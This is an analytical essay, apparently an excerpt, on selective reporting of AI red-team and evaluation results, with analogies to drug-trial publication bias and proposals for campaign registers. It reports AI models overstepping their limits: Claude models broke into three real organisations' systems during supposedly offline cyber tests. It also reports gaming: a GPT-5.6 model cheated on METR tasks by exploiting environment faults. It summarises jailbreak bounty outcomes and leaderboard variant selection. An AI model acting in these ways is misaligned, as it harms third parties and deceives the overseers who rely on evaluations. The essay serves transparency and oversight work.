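| Positive (38) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Journals published 51 antidepressant trials, and 94% of them appeared positive. Of all the trials in the FDA's files, 51% were positive. The published articles also overstated the drugs' average effect by about a third, reporting 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data.

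Journals reported success for 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive, and for 11 of the 36 others. A positive trial was therefore only 3.2 times as likely as one of the others to lead to an article reporting success. For someone who knew that a trial existed, the lack of an article was much stronger evidence. Of the 36 other trials, 22 went unpublished, compared with 1 of the 38 positive ones, so the lack of an article favoured a disappointing result by a factor of 23. Few doctors could use this evidence, because they didn't know which trials to look for.

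The 11 conversions correspond to a red team ruling a result "out of scope". Each of these articles highlighted a positive result instead of the main outcome the researchers had specified beforehand, and nine omitted that outcome altogether. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* uses the same data and reports that two of the drugs, fluoxetine and a slow-release form of paroxetine, had no unpublished trials. The FDA's figures for their effects were still about 10% lower than the journals'.

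That paper also includes funnel plots of the published trials. A funnel plot shows each study's result against its size, and a gap where small studies with unimpressive results should be suggests that some are missing. None of the 12 plots showed an obvious gap. One likely reason is that the unpublished trials weren't especially small, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153 for the published ones.

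Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the results or journals had rejected them. Readers don't need to know this to interpret an article, because only the combined effect of non-submission and rejection enters the likelihood.

Reporting had improved by the time of the follow-up study. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Of the other 15, journals reported seven accurately, compared with three of 36 in the original study (four of 37 by the update's count). Six remained unpublished. One article pooled the last two, changed the method of handling patients who dropped out, and reported a positive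 result.

The inflation of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero when the researchers counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved. They suggest that new rules on registering trials and publishing results played a major part, but think the change might have happened anyway. The sample was small and covered a single class of drug.

Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, whereas journals accurately reported every trial of the two newest drugs. A reader's prior on the number of hidden results should therefore probably vary by company.

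Suppose red-team results reached readers at the same rates as these trials, with clean campaigns in place of positive trials. A report of 300 clean attempts would then favour the strong system by a factor of 2.4 at the older drugs' rates and 4.4 at the newer drugs' rates. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, since nobody has a file of red-team campaigns like the FDA's from which to measure the real rates.

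### When silence is bad news

Economists have a reason to expect that hiding results won't work. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not lie, and a buyer who knows how many facts the salesman has. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when each side responds sensibly to the other, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

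Suppose buyers know that every developer has run one campaign, and that the campaigns found zero, one, two or three attacks, each equally often. If no developer published, buyers would assume the average of 1.5 for each. Developers with zero or one would gain by publishing, and once they did, buyers would assume an average of 2.5 for the rest. Developers with two would then publish as well, and buyers would know that those still silent had found three. Harbaugh and To (2005) call this the standard "unraveling" result and say it has shaped long-running debates over whether governments need to require disclosure.

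Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A reader who knows about all 20 campaigns but sees only the best is in the same position. That reader correctly assigns a likelihood ratio of 1.6 but loses most of what the 20 campaigns could have shown.

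The result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledged this and suggested, but did not carry out, a study of a salesman whose number of facts is random and impossible to verify. In that case a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never ran a test. The table assumes that developers publish clean campaigns and hide broken ones, and shows what a reader who starts at even odds should conclude when a developer publishes nothing.

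| Chance that the developer ran a campaign | Probability that the system is strong, after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 48% |

If everyone knows that the developer ran a campaign, silence is as damaging as publishing the bad result. But if testing is rare, silence does the developer almost no harm, so a developer with a broken system has good reason to keep quiet.

The same reasoning applies to the number of campaigns. For the reader with the three-way prior, a clean report favoured the strong system by a factor of 4. A developer that had run only one campaign could raise this to 15 by proving that there had been no others. Developers that had run two would then want to prove that they had run no more than two, and eventually readers would take a report that left out the number as a sign that there had been many. But this works only if readers can check the number,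 which is partly what trial registers are for. If they can't, a developer that ran 20 campaigns can claim to have run one.

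## What published AI red-team reports leave out

Red teaming has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so nobody can measure how selective the published reports are. In several cases, though, a fuller account came out later, or the first account had enough detail for a reader to count the results differently.

### Over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested a prototype of its classifiers through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. The company invited 405 people to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about 183 took an active part. A jailbreak counted as universal only if, on all ten questions, it drew out at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Participants sent in 113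 reports over two months, and none met that standard.

Anthropic's publicised figure of "over 3,000 hours" is, if anything, low. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, although it relies partly on participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

The count of zero universal jailbreaks depends more on what Anthropic decided to count. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the deployment software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after a classifier had flagged the reply, and they didn't count it against the classifiers. That makes sense for measuring the classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. If we crudely treat each hour as an independent trial, no success in 4,720 hours gives a 95% upper bound of about one universal jailbreak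 per 1,600 hours. One success raises that bound to about one per 1,000 hours.

Twenty-eight reports were excluded as not applicable, and the definition of "universal" excluded partial successes. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly $3,000 of it for answering surveys. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the goal of a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on some questions would still have shown worrying gaps.

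The paper contains all of this except Willison's objection, so a careful reader can redo the count from it, but not from the hours and the zero alone.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. Anthropic then built an updated version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and in February 2025 it invited the public to attack a demonstration system. Anthropic announced the demonstration in a blog post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which also gives the demonstration's results.

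| | Bug bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype | Updated version |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| People with detailed answers to every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

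The universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of a difference between the two systems than it looks. If testers find such jailbreaks at the same hourly rate in both tests, and find exactly one, there is a 44% chance (3,700/8,420) that they find it in the demonstration. The bounty results did not rule out a rate of one per 3,700 hours.

The four people who got every answer are better evidence. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, two of them used several jailbreaks, which doesn't count as universal but would be just as useful to an attacker. If the success rates were equal, the chance that all four successes would come from the demonstration is about 4%, so the demonstration was probably easier to beat. That isn't surprising, since it had fewer questions and an automated grader that gave participants quick feedback, while most bounty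 participants got one retry after hearing which answers had passed.

The demonstration matters mainly to readers who took the 3,000 hours as evidence about the safeguards Anthropic meant to deploy, rather than about the prototype. Sharma and colleagues had compared the prototype with an improved system, but warned that red teamers had not specifically targeted the improved one.

The demonstration also nearly produced a null result. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. If participants spread their effort evenly, a five-day test would have ended after about 2,600 hours without a success, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that. The company had announced the end date at the start, so it did not choose a convenient moment to stop. But it added cash prizes on the third day, which may have made the later hours more productive than the earlier ones.

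Anthropic's post thanks Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) for red-teaming "other prototype versions", but does not give their results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later generation of the system, likewise thanks three organisations for testing "various versions". Failures of abandoned versions are weak evidence about the final one, but a reader would need the results of these tests to know how often Anthropic's repairs work.

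### Twenty-seven variants before one public score

The best-documented case in AI of choosing one result from many comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that scores models by having visitors vote between two anonymous answers to their question. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test unreleased variants there in private and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. A related leaderboard for vision had another 16 from Meta. Readers who saw Meta's public score could not have known about the other variants.

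Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose.)

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the conclusions. It argued that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. It added that any company may submit as many private variants as it likes, if the site has capacity.

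LMArena is right about the noise. The 95% intervals extend about 21 points either side, so the standard error is about 11 and a 17-point gap between two such scores is unremarkable. But a company that can publish only the highest of many scores benefits from that noise. The highest score among 27 identical copies of a model would on average be about 22 points above the model's true score. On this leaderboard, 17 points was enough to pass four models.

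The gain from variants that really differ is less clear. Singh and colleagues say that testing ten variants added about 100 points in their simulation, but elsewhere they say that testing 20 added about 50. If the variants' scores followed a normal distribution, the first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

Some of that gain would be real, because some variants are better at pleasing voters. Readers also need to know whether the winning variant is the one available to the public. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Meta acknowledged entering a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the leaderboard, and that the unoptimised model did much worse. LMArena updated its policy in September 2025, and the leaderboard now includes only generally available models. That rule helps ensure that the ranked model is one people can use, but it doesn't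 by itself reveal how many variants a company tried.

Nobody has documented the same practice with attack success rates, but it would work the same way. If a company made 300 attempts on each of 27 variants, all with a true success rate of 5%, the variant with the fewest successes would typically show about eight, or 2.7%.

### A report that never came out

In the autumn of 2024, outside experts took part in a red-team exercise connected with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One participant wrote in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the team's report on the vulnerabilities it found was never published. The participant points out that this was in January 2025, when the presidency changed hands, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

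Wired covered the story that August. According to The Decoder's summary, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. Most of the sources are anonymous, and the agency has not confirmed their accounts.

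If the sources are right, the omission may not have caused any bias. An official who wants to avoid all publicity about AI risks would withhold a clean report as readily as a damning one, so readers would lose information about the tested systems without being misled about them. The omission would cause bias if a clean report could have been published. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which makes a blanket rule against publication less likely, at least under the present administration. But one published competition and one missing report are too few to show what the rule was.

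### Incidents that nobody had looked for

A developer can also leave something out because it doesn't know about it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not know of any in June, when it published the system card for Mythos 5, one of the models involved.

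Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and had identified all three by the next day. Neither of the two organisations it had been able to reach had noticed the intrusions.

If a company relies on routine monitoring that rarely detects incidents, a lack of reported incidents tells outsiders almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks it equally likely that testing has or hasn't caused an incident. If routine monitoring would notice an incident 5% of the time, the lack of a report lowers the probability of one from 50% to 49%. If the company has carried out a review that would catch 95% of incidents and found none, the probability falls to 5%.

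The disclosure is unusual in giving an exact count. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found the incidents in six of them, or about 4 in 100,000. That fraction doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack a real system when it has the opportunity, because many of the runs may have given the model no reason to look beyond the simulation. In two of the three scenarios, Claude turned to the real internet after having trouble reaching its simulated target. The number of runs in which Claude had that trouble would be a better denominator, but Anthropic's post doesn't give it. Four of the six runs also came from a single test scenario, so the six are not independent.

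### One evaluation with three results

The research organisation METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating runs.

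| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which assumes that a model that cheated could not have done the task honestly. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated assumes, roughly, that cheating has nothing to do with how hard the model finds a task. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. METR says that none of the three estimates is a robust measurement.

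If METR had published only one figure, readers could have been wrong by a factor of more than 20 without knowing that METR had made a choice. Because it published all three, they can see that the test reveals little about this model's limits. Anthropic's decision about the 128 extra tokens was a similar choice, since the participant had succeeded through a fault in the system around the classifiers.

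METR also discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of this review, and that the informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR published its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same terms.

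If favourable reports are always published and readers know how many evaluations took place, a developer's right to block unfavourable reports doesn't weaken the evidence from a favourable one. A favourable report is then exactly as probable as a favourable result, so its likelihood ratio is unchanged. But if a developer hired five evaluators and released one report, readers who saw only that report would again not know how many campaigns had been run.

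### What system cards report

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and papers on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models. Among the harm rates that classed each outcome as harmful or not, she found only one reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on one another.

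Kaur calls the review preliminary and says she is developing the full audit separately. Until she publishes it, nobody can check how she decided which results to include. The review covers documents from 2023 to May 2025, so it excludes the 2026 system cards.

When a report gives only a percentage, readers can't tell how much to trust it. The Claude 2 model card reports four failures among 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. A report of "about 1%" could mean one failure in 100 prompts, with an interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%, or 100 failures in 10,000, with an interval of 0.8% to 1.2%.

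Some recent figures are more complete. The Gray Swan test of GPT-6 Astra includes both the number of attacks and the number of attempts allowed. Others give only effort, such as the GPU hours in the GPT-5.6 system card and the 1,000 hours in the Fable 5 launch statement. The Fable 5 statement also gives no reason why testing ended when it did.

Retests are even harder to follow because developers often change a system while outsiders are testing it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute between May and August 2025 to "test and improve" the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and gave the institute nonpublic prototypes. This is probably a good way to make a system safer, but it also means that the testers saw a series of versions, so a report on the last one leaves out how the earlier ones did.

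### Whether the reasons for secrecy cover counts

Developers have good reasons for withholding some of this material. Sharma and colleagues left out certain details of their classifiers to keep the system secure. A published jailbreak can also help attackers until the developer has blocked it. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts from its July disclosure to protect the organisations that Claude had broken into. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outside evaluators in confidence, and reasonable for developers to check a report for accidental disclosures.

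These reasons mostly concern methods, transcripts and designs, and seldom apply to the number of attempts, the number of successes or the date testing stopped. Sharma and colleagues kept parts of their system secret but still published the total number of reports and how many succeeded on each question, from four for the hardest to more than 30 for the easiest. Anthropic published the number of runs it had reviewed while withholding most transcripts, and was discussing with METR an independent review that would include all of them.

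Publishing counts can do harm. A breakdown by category could direct attackers to the weakest one, and a report that a team broke a system in ten minutes might encourage people to try. A developer could deal with the first problem by giving only totals for the whole campaign, or by delaying the breakdown until the weakness is repaired. The second is harder to avoid because the time to a successful attack is one of the most useful results for readers. But the AI Security Institute has published such times for two systems, which suggests that it considers the risk acceptable in at least some cases.

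Commercial secrecy can also justify delaying disclosure. Singh and colleagues accept that companies have valid reasons to test models anonymously before release, since the number of variants on a leaderboard may reveal what a company is about to launch. Once the model is out, that reason no longer applies, and the company can report how many variants it tried without revealing how it built them.

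The stated purpose of the review in METR's agreement with OpenAI was to protect confidential information, but OpenAI's legal right of review also covered conclusions about risk that depended on that information. A narrower agreement could let the developer remove technical details while guaranteeing the evaluator the right to publish its counts and overall conclusion.

Developers also have a motive unrelated to security for not reporting every campaign. A company that publishes all its campaigns, including the ones that found attacks, puts itself at a disadvantage as long as readers can't check how many its rivals ran.

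## Registration and complete records of attempts

Medicine has a similar problem with unpublished results and deals with it partly through trial registers. Researchers enter a trial in a public database before enrolling patients, so others can later check that it took place and what it was meant to measure. A register of red-team campaigns would show how many a developer had begun, but readers need several other facts to interpret a clean result.

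### What a reader needs

Suppose a developer reports 300 attempts on its new system with no successes. The table gives an invented record of everything that led up to that report.

| Campaign | Version | Attempts planned | Attempts made | Successes | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 300 | 120 | 1 | Attack found, system repaired |
| 2 | B | 300 | 210 | 1 | Attack found, system repaired |
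| 3 | C | 300 | 40 | 0 | Testing tool broke down |
| 4 | C | 300 | 300 | 0 | Plan completed |

A reader who sees only the fourth campaign will think the evidence favours the strong system (p = 0.1%) over the weak one (p = 1%) by a factor of 15. Someone with the whole record who regards version C as a new system can count all 340 attempts on it, which raises the factor to 22. A more cautious reader may assume that neither repair had any effect and pool all the attempts, which gives two successes in 670 and a factor of 4.2.

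The last column matters for campaign 3, which ended because a tool broke. The breakage had nothing to do with the system, so the 40 clean attempts count in full. If the developer had instead withdrawn access after seeing a promising lead, and campaigns on weak systems were eight times as likely to end that way, the factor of 22 would fall to 2.7.

The record should also include the rule for excluding runs, written before the campaign starts. Otherwise the team can see a success and then decide that it was out of scope.

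Finally, the record needs to include the plan and its date. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for jailbreaking by its success criteria, the distribution of goals the attackers pursue, and conditions such as their resources and information. A plan could state these, along with how long the campaign will last and what the team will do after a success. A frequentist could then calculate the test's false-pass probability.

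### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for a developer to complete before it uses a null result in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. She says that a laboratory already holds all the data the template requires when it runs the evaluation. The table compares the fields with the items above.

| What the reader needs | What can go wrong without it | Related fields in the template |
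|---|---|---|
| The plan and its date | The developer chooses the question or the length of the test after seeing results | Smallest effect the test should detect, fixed in advance |
| Number of campaigns begun | The developer publishes the best of many | None |
| Attempts and successes in each | A percentage hides the sample size, or dependent attempts pass as independent | Trial unit, number of trials, number of successes, responses per prompt, correlation |
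| Why each campaign ended | The reader misses an informative stopping rule | None |
| Repairs between campaigns | A clean retest hides earlier failures | None |
| Rule for excluding runs | Successes disappear as "out of scope" | None, though the named harm category and threat model help |

Most of the other fields concern how much a single campaign can show, such as the chance that the procedure would break an unsafe system. A developer that had run 20 campaigns and published only the clean one could fill in all 22 fields accurately for that campaign. The template would give a likelihood ratio of 15 for the strong system, when the right figure is 1.6. Kaur wants one template for each harm category and model, so a scrupulous developer might enter the totals for all 20 campaigns, but readers couldn't tell from the fields whether it had.

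Kaur recommends preregistration as a separate reform. Developers would state the harm categories, the rates they want to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria "before deployment decisions are made". That deadline is too late to prevent selective reporting, because a developer could run several campaigns, write a plan that suits the best one, and register it the week before release. Developers would need to register the plan before the first attempt.

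### What trial registers achieved

The United States created its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, under a 1997 law. An entry includes the trial's purpose, its design and its primary outcome, the main result by which the researchers will judge the treatment. Since 2005, the members of an international committee of medical journal editors have required registration as a condition of publication.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, but all 25 published later were. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) and two of the later ones (8%).

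The success rate may have fallen after registration because researchers could no longer choose their main result after the trial. Unpublished trials probably don't explain the fall, since an earlier analysis had found that 97% of trials this large were published. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main one. If researchers could have made those measures the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their main measure. That is close to the rate before registration.

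The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because every registered trial in the sample is also a later one. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline. They found that placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods, which counts against the idea that later drugs were tested against stronger treatments. But by the later period ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running trials.

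Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids the problem with dates, but the results conflict. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) reported favourable findings, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. The researchers suggest that companies may have been quick to register trials they expected to succeed. Careful researchers may also be more likely to register, so registration might not have caused the gap in the first study.

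Registers have more clearly made it possible to catch researchers changing their outcomes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, compared 559 published trials with their register entries:

- Four had no entry.
- Researchers had registered 92 only after the trial was over.
- The entries for 74 had no clear primary outcome.
- Of the remaining 389, 130 had changed at least one primary outcome by publication.

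That leaves 259 trials, or 46%, in which researchers made a clear plan in time and followed it. Trials with a changed outcome reported effects about 16% larger on average. When the researchers left out trials that compared more than two groups, the gap shrank to 4%, well within sampling error, so its size is uncertain.

*Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* also found a changed primary outcome in 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 of those reports justified the change. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes the COMPare project, which checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. The trial reports left out 354 outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance and added 357 new ones without saying so. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a 2024 study of stroke trials in which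 negative findings tended to go with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones.

A red-team register would probably have the same weakness as trial registers. A plan such as "We will test the model's safeguards" is as useless as a trial entry without a clear outcome, and a precise plan helps only if somebody compares it with the report.

### Proving that a log is complete

A developer may not want rivals or attackers to read its plans. It can still prove when it wrote them by using a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters. Anyone who has the document can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string or find a different document that gives the same one. A developer could use this as follows:

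1. Before each campaign, it writes the plan, adds a long random number and publishes the hash with the date. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short plan and check the guess.
2. When the campaign ends, it publishes the hash of a second entry, which contains the number of attempts and successes, the reason for stopping and the hash of the previous entry.
3. It later publishes the plan and the counts, or shows them to an auditor, who recomputes the hashes.

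Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so the developer can't alter or delete an old entry without changing every later hash. The log doesn't have to describe any attack. If an auditor may need to check the transcripts, the developer can keep them and record their hashes in the log.

A developer could still register 20 plans and reveal only one. Readers would at least see 20 hashes and could treat every plan that stays sealed as a campaign that found an attack. That would give the developer a reason to reveal the rest, as in Milgrom's argument about the salesman.

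The hashes can't show that the developer registered every campaign. To check that, an outsider has to compare the register with records that weren't made for the check, such as the system's access logs or the payments to red-team contractors. Suppose a developer ran 20 campaigns and left three that broke its safeguards out of the register. An auditor who picks five campaigns at random from the access logs has a 60% chance of finding at least one of the three, and one who picks ten has an 89% chance.

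An audit that finds nothing missing also makes a clean report more convincing. Suppose a reader initially gives a 5% probability that the developer conceals campaigns in this way and could always produce a clean report. The likelihood ratio for the strong system then cannot exceed 20. After the auditor checks five campaigns and finds nothing wrong, the probability of concealment falls to about 2%, and the limit rises to about 49. After ten campaigns with nothing wrong, the limit is about 180.

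An outside evaluator could also keep the record from the start. If testers can reach the system only through accounts that the evaluator issues, the evaluator can count campaigns and attempts without judging the results. But a developer that hires five evaluators has five partial records, none of which covers tests by the developer's own staff, and someone would have to combine them.

### What the rules require

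The EU AI Act's *Article 55* has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. They must conduct and document adversarial testing, including red teaming, and the testers can be internal or independent (*Recital 114*). The duty to document testing presumably covers campaigns that found no attacks as well as those that did, so it is the closest legal requirement to a complete record. But Article 55 doesn't list what the documentation must contain or require providers to publish it, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

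Providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers may comply in other ways and that the Commission will start enforcement in August 2026.

Companies that sign the Code carry out a full risk assessment before release. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they add safeguards and start the assessment again. They tell the EU's AI Office what measures they have taken, but the part of the Code that sets out this cycle doesn't require them to publish how many rounds it took. Signatories also run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points during development, which don't have to meet the Code's full evaluation standards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must use qualified independent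 evaluators unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't secure any after reasonable efforts.

The Code recognises the value of records made at the time, though only for serious incidents. One of its recitals explains that companies can't document an incident only in retrospect, because by then the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost. The same can happen to information about a red-team campaign abandoned six months before release.

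The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, with the results, whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the duty does not cover campaigns aimed at lesser harms.

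A summary of results can leave out campaigns. The law prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and reporting only the one clean campaign out of 20 might count as misleading. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and it isn't clear how a court would treat such an omission.

None of these provisions requires a developer to publish a list of every campaign it has begun. Kaur doesn't think technical standards fill the gap either, and she attributes the weak statistics of current evaluation programmes to the lack of field-wide standards.

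The Illinois law could still make a voluntary register enforceable. From 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and an outside auditor must check their compliance every year. The auditor can see unredacted material, though the developer may insist on security measures such as reading it on the premises. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the findings. The law doesn't require developers to promise to register every campaign on catastrophic risks, but if a developer included that promise in its framework, the auditor would have to check whether the developer had kept it.

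### Objections to registration

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers traditionally looked for weaknesses without trying to measure them. A team with that goal doesn't need a sample size, and an exploitable weakness is worth fixing whether or not anyone planned the search that found it.

Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish descriptive statements from inferential and evaluative claims. "Our team made 300 attempts and none succeeded" is descriptive and needs no plan. "Attacks succeed less than 1% of the time" is an inference beyond those attempts, and "the system is safe enough to release" is an evaluation. Exploratory teams could reasonably skip registration if nobody used their results for inferences or evaluations.

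However, a developer can wait until it sees the outcome to label a campaign as exploration or measurement. If a campaign counts as exploration whenever it finds an attack and as measurement whenever it doesn't, every measurement will be clean, whether the system is strong or weak. The developer therefore has to choose the label before the campaign starts. It could register a campaign as exploratory with a single line, and readers would know not to treat a clean result as a passed test.

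Registering a bad test also doesn't make it informative. A developer can register and fully report a campaign whose judge misses half the successful attacks.

Another objection is that plans hamper discovery, because good attackers follow leads that nobody could have listed in advance. This would be a serious problem if the plan had to specify the attacks, but a plan such as "one team, up to 40 hours, this category of harm, these criteria for success" leaves the attackers free to try anything within those limits. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, so what the attackers do during it doesn't change the sample size.

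Registration still has drawbacks. If the attackers discover halfway through that they should have been looking for a different kind of failure, they have to register a new campaign and start counting again. If outside testers publish their plan in advance, the developer could also learn from it which safeguards to strengthen before the test, though the testers can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the plan.

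Bayesians who have all the data don't need to know the planned number of attempts, and none of the likelihood ratios for the four-campaign record used it. But they still need to know about the repairs, the exclusions and the reasons for stopping, and whether there were any other campaigns. A developer can't credibly show that there were no others by writing the list after the results are in, so the dates on the entries are useful even to a reader who ignores the plans.
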